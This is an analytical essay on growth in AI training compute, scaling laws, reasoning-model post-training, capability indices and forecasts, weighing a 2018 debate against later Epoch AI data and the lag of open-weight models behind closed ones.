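All these figures count only the compute used in a model's final training run. This was a reasonable stand-in for total development compute while the final run made up much of it. For models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues assumed that all development, including experiments and failed attempts, took between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run.

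OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out before it. Epoch AI attributes this to post-training, the stage after a model's first pass over large amounts of text. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for the first pass as for post-training. In late 2024 researchers developed better ways to use post-training for "reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods could match a model's earlier performance with a tenth of the first-pass compute. Training that had cost $200 million for the first pass and $2 million for post-training could then cost $20 million for the first pass and the same $2 million for post-training.

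OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, and it was under pressure from competitors. It put less compute into its main model but used more for research and development overall, and its spending on that compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has published no figure to confirm this, but Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than 10^26 operations each, and often considerably less. This is at most a fifth of Grok 4's total. The figure includes post-training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models may have used more,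 since the disclosure covered only "most" models. However, Anthropic said that some of the models that used no more than 10^26 operations had advanced the frontier of capability. GPT-4 had used about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023, so compute for some of the leading models had grown at most fivefold in three years.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, attributes this to rapid improvement in algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need huge amounts of it to run experiments, generate artificial training data and do reinforcement learning.

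A laboratory's total compute has grown faster than these runs suggest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year. Growth in the compute used for final runs seems to have slowed sharply at some leading developers since 2023, but OpenAI's total compute shows no such slowdown, though much of it serves customers.

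### How long can the present growth last?

Epoch AI says on its dashboard that the growth in training compute is set to continue through 2030. It is more doubtful in its May 2026 newsletter, for reasons that are similar to Carey's but apply to the whole industry.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Their compute was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total was growing about threefold. They can outpace the total for a while by taking a larger share of it. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with 20 per cent and grow at these rates have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

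For the supply of compute itself to grow fourfold a year, investment would have to more than double annually, even allowing for better chips. If investment is $1 trillion in 2027, even doubling it every year would take it to $16 trillion in 2031, about 15 per cent of the world's present output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Carey made a similar argument about his own trend in 2018.

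The supply of AI computing power is already growing more slowly than at the start of the boom. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Training runs that grow by a factor of 5 a year take up a rising share of that stock. The share is still small, so supply would not stop a single company from soon training a much larger model if it were willing to put other work aside.

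The length of training runs also limits growth in compute. A laboratory that waits can start with better chips and algorithms, so a very long run risks being out of date before it ends. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that the largest will reach this length around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stopped getting longer, laboratories would need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

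A company can also decide to slow down its training. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2018 analysis and now runs Anthropic, announced in November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay has only a small effect on the compute trend, since compute that grows 5 times a year grows about 20 per cent in six weeks.

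## Did AI progress slow, and did extra compute bring less than expected?

The slowdown in AI progress that Garfinkel expected did not happen. The compute used in the largest training runs grew less than half as fast after 2018 as it had on OpenAI's chart, but AI systems kept improving, and they have improved faster since late 2024. It is harder to tell whether extra compute brought less than expected, because much of the improvement came from other sources.

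### How fast has AI improved?

Epoch AI combines models' results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The units are arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI finds that the record score among models without step-by-step reasoning rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and from then until June 2026 the overall record rose by 14 points a year, from 137 to 162. Training compute for leading language models grew about 5 times a year throughout.

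The record score sometimes goes months without rising. GPT-4's record had stood for almost a year when Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points in February 2024, which could have looked like Garfinkel's slowdown. In the data for 1 September 2026, no model had beaten the score Claude Fable 5 set in June, and the record was almost 3 points below the trend line. That gap is within Epoch AI's margin of error, and the wait was shorter than the one between December 2024 and March 2025.

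Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the acceleration was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and comparing how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures: the "time horizon" calculated by the evaluation group METR (how long a person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the ECI. On these, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as their predecessors. Scores on the fourth, a programming test called WeirdML that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, rose at a constant rate.

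The three faster measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, so laboratories can train models by trial and error. Progress may have sped up less elsewhere. But even WeirdML shows no slowdown. A bigger gap in the evidence is that the ECI has almost no data from before 2023, so it can't show whether progress dipped around 2018, when compute growth slowed.

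Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. Models reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

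In the same month, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would achieve a result of this kind was about 2054.

The predictions Todd scored date from 2024 and 2025, so they don't show what people expected in 2018. They do count against Garfinkel's suggestion that people would be "underwhelmed" by AI's progress, at least in technical ability. On the economy, by contrast, Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

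### Scaling laws

Garfinkel's argument depended on the returns on compute, but nobody in the 2018 debate had a number for them. OpenAI published one for language models 13 months later, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The team trained networks of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Dario Amodei co-wrote both this paper and "AI and Compute".

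A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts: the lower the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that if researchers choose the best model size for the compute they have, loss falls as a small power of compute:

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, with C in petaflop/s-days

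Doubling compute (C) cuts the loss by 3.4 per cent, since 2^−0.050 is 0.966. This relationship held over eight orders of magnitude of compute.

| Increase in compute | Doublings | Loss compared with the start | Time needed at 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 97% | 5 months |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 89% | 1.4 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 71% | 4.3 years |
| 1 million times | 20 | 50% | 8.6 years |

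Halving the loss takes a million times as much compute, which seems to strongly support Garfinkel. But the returns were regular, so a laboratory could estimate in advance what a much larger run would achieve, which made the run easier to justify. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend failing at the largest sizes they tried, although they noted that it must eventually flatten.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) made one important mistake about how to divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. It recommended using ten times as much compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Kaplan's team had used the same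 learning-rate schedule for every run. This schedule sets how sharply a model adjusts as training goes on. Halfway through a long schedule, a model performs worse than one whose schedule was designed to end there, so training on less text looked less effective than it was.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It used the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the training text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

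They also proposed a different formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, while A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. E is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result from partly reconstructed data, disputes the fitted numbers and their margins of error. But two methods that don't use this formula also led to the advice to scale N and D equally.

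The floor matters for judging returns. If it is 1.7 and a model's loss is 2.0, better training can remove at most 0.3. Cutting the loss by 3.4 per cent, or about 0.07, removes over a fifth of that.

Small improvements in prediction can also produce large gains in useful ability. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes the task on 37 per cent of attempts. Halving its error rate raises this to 61 per cent, and halving it again raises it to 78 per cent. Each halving doubles the length of the task that the model can complete half the time. Todd attributes some of his low forecasts to missing a similar point, that going from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark can represent as much progress as going from 10 to 20.

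### How much of the progress came from compute?

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that scaling had produced about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade. Better algorithms and data account for most of the rest. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that new training techniques and better data cut the cost of developing a model of a given quality about threefold each year. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, compute supplies 2.3 of the 3.9 yearly doublings in effective compute, or about 60 per cent, which roughly agrees with the 2024 estimate.

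With these figures, the worked example can be redone in real units. Of the 6 ECI points that models gained each year before reasoning models arrived, about 3.6 would have come from compute, or 1.5 points per doubling. If compute had gone back to doubling every two years, progress would have fallen to about 3.2 points a year. So Garfinkel was probably right that a return to Moore's law would have slowed AI progress considerably, but compute growth never fell that far.

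The fall might have been even larger, because some efficiency gains depend on scale. Hoffmann and colleagues' correction, for example, saves little compute on small runs and a lot on big ones, because the older rule makes a model another 1.7 times too large relative to the new one with every tenfold increase in compute. Finding better methods also takes compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, rather than for final training runs and serving customers.

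Since 2024, however, the best models have improved far more than their training compute can explain. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was among them, and it scored 21 ECI points higher than GPT-4. At the earlier rate, tripling compute (1.6 doublings) would have added about 2.4 points.

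Reasoning post-training accounts for much of the difference. Epoch AI attributes a tenfold saving to it, which is equivalent to about two years of ordinary efficiency gains arriving almost at once. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data and that the saving varies between benchmarks.

### The case against reinforcement learning

Laboratories produce reasoning models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that this method gives poor returns on compute. He compared two charts of mathematics competition results that OpenAI had published with o1, its first full reasoning model. Using 100 times as much compute when answering questions raised the model's score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while the same increase in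 reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's results for o3 fitted the pattern, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the score from 26 to 88 per cent.

Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning provides very little information. A model can learn from every token of text during pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. He estimated that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

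The early gains from reinforcement learning took little extra compute because laboratories had been doing so little of it. If reinforcement learning adds 1 per cent to the compute used in training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9 per cent. But xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested that reinforcement learning already used about as much compute as pre-training. From there, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning would have to grow a million-fold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which had taken about 100 times more pre-training compute. He expected AI to progress more slowly as a result.

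This is Garfinkel's argument that rapid progress depended on growth that couldn't last, applied to a new input. Epoch AI raised a similar concern in September 2025. It cited an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, and thought such growth unlikely to last much more than a year.

The slowdown hasn't appeared in the ECI so far either. The record score rose by 12 points in the eight months from October 2025 to June 2026, slightly faster than the trend of 14 points a year. Ord may still be right about reinforcement learning, since laboratories can make progress in other ways, such as letting models think for longer.

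Training figures leave out the cost of longer reasoning. In one early example that Ord examined, most of a reasoning model's improvement over the model it was built from came from reasoning about 30 times as long, and a company pays for that extra reasoning every time someone uses the model. Falling prices offset some of this cost. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But comparing capability with training compute alone makes the returns since 2024 look better than they were.

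### Did reaching the brain's level of compute matter?

Garfinkel had allowed that the optimistic reading might work if AI needed only a fixed amount of compute, set by the human brain. Carey had calculated one such target in 2018. He used a median estimate of 10^18 operations a second to simulate a brain. Over 18 years, this comes to 7 million petaflop/s-days, or about 6 × 10^26 operations. He expected the largest training runs to reach this level by early 2022.

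Grok 4 nearly reached it in July 2025, with about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly three years later than Carey had extrapolated. It scored 146.9 on the ECI, slightly below o3, which had come out three months earlier and used less than an eighth as much compute.

Carey argued that a system with this much compute would match an 18-year-old only if it also learned as efficiently as a person, from similar data and with similar built-in knowledge. Because AI systems learn more slowly, he also worked out a higher target. AlphaGo Zero played about 2.5 million games of Go before it surpassed the best humans, which would take a person some 285 years at an hour a game. Simulating a brain for that long would take about 9 × 10^27 operations. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold each year from Grok 4's level, it will reach that total in the first half of 2027.

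Neither target is precise enough to test the idea of a threshold. Carey's lowest estimate for the 18-year simulation was 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already exceeded. His highest was 350 billion times larger. He thought AGI could arrive before or after the Go-based target.

Cotra's more detailed 2020 forecast, known as "Bio Anchors", centred on the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, the blogger Scott Alexander judged her premises impressively accurate but her conclusion twenty years too late. That figure could change, because he was comparing her conclusion with more recent forecasts.

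Alexander mostly blames Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. It relied on the only measurement then available, by Danny Hernandez and a colleague at OpenAI, which turned out to be far too low. Others suspect that social pressure kept the forecast date far enough away to seem respectable, since a model with so many uncertain inputs can be adjusted to give almost any date. Alexander thinks this is less likely, because Cotra had little choice about the input that mattered most. In either case, the forecast was too pessimistic about how fast AI would progress. Garfinkel had doubted that anyone could make a threshold argument convincing. Cotra's premises held up better than he might have expected, except that she underestimated algorithmic progress, which his own post had left out.

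### Do only the best-funded projects matter?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer a partial test of Garfinkel's caveat about the best-funded projects. Their developers generally have less compute than the leading American companies, so if having the most compute is decisive, these models should be well behind those companies' models.

Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the ECI. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

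How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis, which puts GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, level with GPT-5.4. By that measure, GLM-5.2 is about three and a half months behind. On the ECI, it scores 4.5 points below GPT-5.4, and closed models had passed its score seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers may be tuning open models to well-known tests, which would inflate their scores on the public benchmarks.

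Even ten months is short given the difference in resources. DeepSeek trained V3, the best open model of late 2024, with a tenth of the compute used for the next best, Meta's Llama 3. Epoch AI also finds that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the performance of frontier models within about a year.

This supports Garfinkel's caveat only in part. The companies behind the best open models still have far more compute than a typical researcher, and they can copy methods that the leaders have already shown to work. New capabilities have mostly appeared first in the largest companies' models, the part of the field that OpenAI's data described. The leaders' compute therefore helps determine when a capability first appears, but others can match them in less than a year.
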